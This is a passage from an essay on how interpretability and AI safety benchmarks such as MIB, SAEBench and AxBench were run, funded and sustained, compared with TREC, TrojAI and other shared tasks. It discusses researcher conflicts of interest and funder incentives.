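A high CPR is good for the first purpose, and a low CMD is good for the second. Averaging over circuit sizes also prevents authors from reporting results only for the size that favors their method.

The other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given concept, such as the country a city is in. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons.

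Each of the three teams had a stake in a method it tested. Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two lead authors, had led the development of DAS, and two other MIB authors had helped to invent the method that did best at finding circuits. Neel Nanda, the last author of SAEBench, had co-invented Matryoshka. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which beat every other method in the comparison that steers by adding to the model's internal activity.

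One innocent explanation is that people who invent good methods may also care more about measuring them. Another, for DAS, is that it was the only method in its track that learned its features from examples of the target concept. Wu and colleagues also reported that a plain prompt beat their new method. But all three comparisons were run by people with a stake in the result, which Boulesteix and colleagues' second criterion is meant to exclude. A coordinated comparison would have let the advocates of other methods run those methods themselves.

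### What other researchers did with the protocols

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues warned that poor labels might partly explain the SAEs' bad result, because an automatic system had inferred which concept each feature represented. They also tried selecting features with labelled examples, but this didn't improve steering. Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used their own supervised procedure to select and label the SAE features. With these features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark.

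Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. Their procedure gives SAEs more help than the original comparison did, so it doesn't prove that Wu and colleagues made a mistake. But because both teams used the same test, their disagreement is much narrower than it would otherwise have been. If Wu and colleagues had invited SAE specialists to take part from the start, readers might have had both results in January 2025.

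Other researchers built new tests. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for the interpretability of SAEs, appeared six months after SAEBench and cites it. A new benchmark may fix a real weakness in the old one, but it also makes results harder to compare. The first three benchmarks also had separate protocols, even though their teams readily shared models and data. All three used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and SAEBench and MIB both included an existing test called RAVEL. One would expect teams to write separate protocols if a new protocol earns more credit than an old one.

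MIB went furthest towards a coordinated comparison. In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited anyone to enter methods under MIB's protocol. Entrants uploaded their circuits or features, and the organisers scored them on private test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods.

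The count of four teams overstates the interest from outside, because two of the teams had eight members in common and another included two of the organisers. Teams didn't have to package their code for someone else's server, as they did in TrojAI. That made entering much easier, so effort alone probably doesn't explain the low turnout.

Combining several existing methods gave the best CPR scores, and discarding connections with inconsistent effects gave especially good CMD scores, but no method was best on both. In the concept track, the two new methods clearly beat DAS on some tasks, but Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods may find concepts that the model doesn't use.

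The results also had many gaps. The method with the best CPR scores covered only three of the eleven listed combinations of model and task. Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams may have lacked memory or computing time, for instance because they couldn't get enough GPUs before the deadline. A funder could fix this fairly cheaply by lending computers to entrants, as the Department of Energy did for AMIP.

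The workshop also partly addressed the problem of shared credit. The organisers wrote a joint summary, and at least three of the teams published their own short papers in the proceedings, so a student who entered could be first author of a paper. But a workshop paper usually counts for less than one at a large conference, so the reward may still have been too small to attract many people.

### Whether safety research is different

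Safety researchers might seem more likely than others to organise coordinated comparisons, because many of them share a purpose beyond their careers. They can also publish the results without formal review on sites such as the Alignment Forum, where they discuss their work. SAEBench took two of its seven designs from posts there.

Safety research also has funders with an interest in the whole field. AxBench, SAEBench and MIB all acknowledge grants from Open Philanthropy, as do the organisers of the BlackboxNLP task. A single group gains little from helping its rivals, but a funder that supports many groups benefits when any of them avoids a bad method, so it could pay for work that no single grantee would choose to do.

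This money helped to support three protocols in four months. The grants may have been for the teams' research in general, so Open Philanthropy may never have had to decide whether the field needed three. MIB names ten funders, and much of the support was personal fellowships. SAEBench came out of MATS, the fellowship programme, and credits the programme's setting with making such a varied collaboration possible. These arrangements are good for starting a benchmark, but fellows move on, and a personal grant doesn't oblige anyone to maintain a leaderboard for five years.

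AxBench and MIB tested SAEs in different ways, and both found them disappointing compared with simpler alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. This agreement is more convincing than three results from one protocol would be, since a hidden flaw in that protocol could affect all three. But separate tests can't produce a common ranking, because each team chose different methods and measures.

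The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project favours work that goes beyond incremental improvements. A funder could instead ask for proposals to run repeated comparisons. It would pay for computing, the inventors' time and someone to maintain the data and software. It would also have to promise money for a second round before anyone knew whether the first had produced a surprising result.

The record of safety research, like TMLR's willingness to publish comparisons, suggests that reviewers aren't the only obstacle. SAEBench and MIB both appeared at ICML, and researchers can post rejected papers on the field's own forum. Yet MIB's open call drew only four overlapping teams, while AlgoPerf drew ten. Part of that gap may be because AlgoPerf offered prize money and optimizers interest far more people than circuits do. But if reviewers' preference for novelty were the only barrier, MIB's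 call should have drawn more teams.

This isn't a clean test of the other academic incentives. Many safety researchers want university or company jobs, and employers may care more about a conference paper than a forum post. Researchers who share a purpose can also disagree about what to work on. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may reasonably prefer trying a new idea to spending months measuring old ones.

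### Which comparisons lasted

The length of the funding explains some of what happened to these projects, but not all of it:

| Comparison | Main source of money | Groups running their own methods or tests | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | US government | 25 in the first year | Still inviting participants in 2024, after more than 30 years |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Four funded teams and some outsiders | Rounds stopped around the end of 2024, but the data remained available |
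| Joint tests by AI institutes | Member governments | Three in the cybersecurity strand in 2025 | Continued without the US, with a two-country test in 2026 |
| AxBench | Partly Open Philanthropy | One | Other researchers used the protocol in 2026 |
| SAEBench | Open Philanthropy, with donated computing | One | Another team released a separate SAE benchmark within six months |
| MIB | Mixed grants and fellowships | Four overlapping teams in the open call | Organisers kept the leaderboard open after the 2025 contest |

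TrojAI is the clearest case of a well-supported protocol that ended when its programme did. NIST ran the tests for both TrojAI and TREC, so a lack of technical skill can't explain why only TREC lasted. TREC was NIST's own long-term project, whereas TrojAI was another agency's programme and was planned to end.

A comparison can also last without a large programme behind it. The nanoGPT speedrun has kept going since 2024, partly because entries are quick to check and the test doesn't have to be remade for every round. By contrast, TrojAI's staff had to train hundreds of new models for many of its rounds, and TREC needs new questions and people to judge the answers.

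MIB falls somewhere in between. Its hidden test data already exist, so keeping the leaderboard open requires little more than a server and someone to answer questions. That may be enough for a few years. But the models it uses date from 2024 or earlier, and the organisers will eventually have to add newer ones, rerun the old methods on them and find someone to pay for the work.
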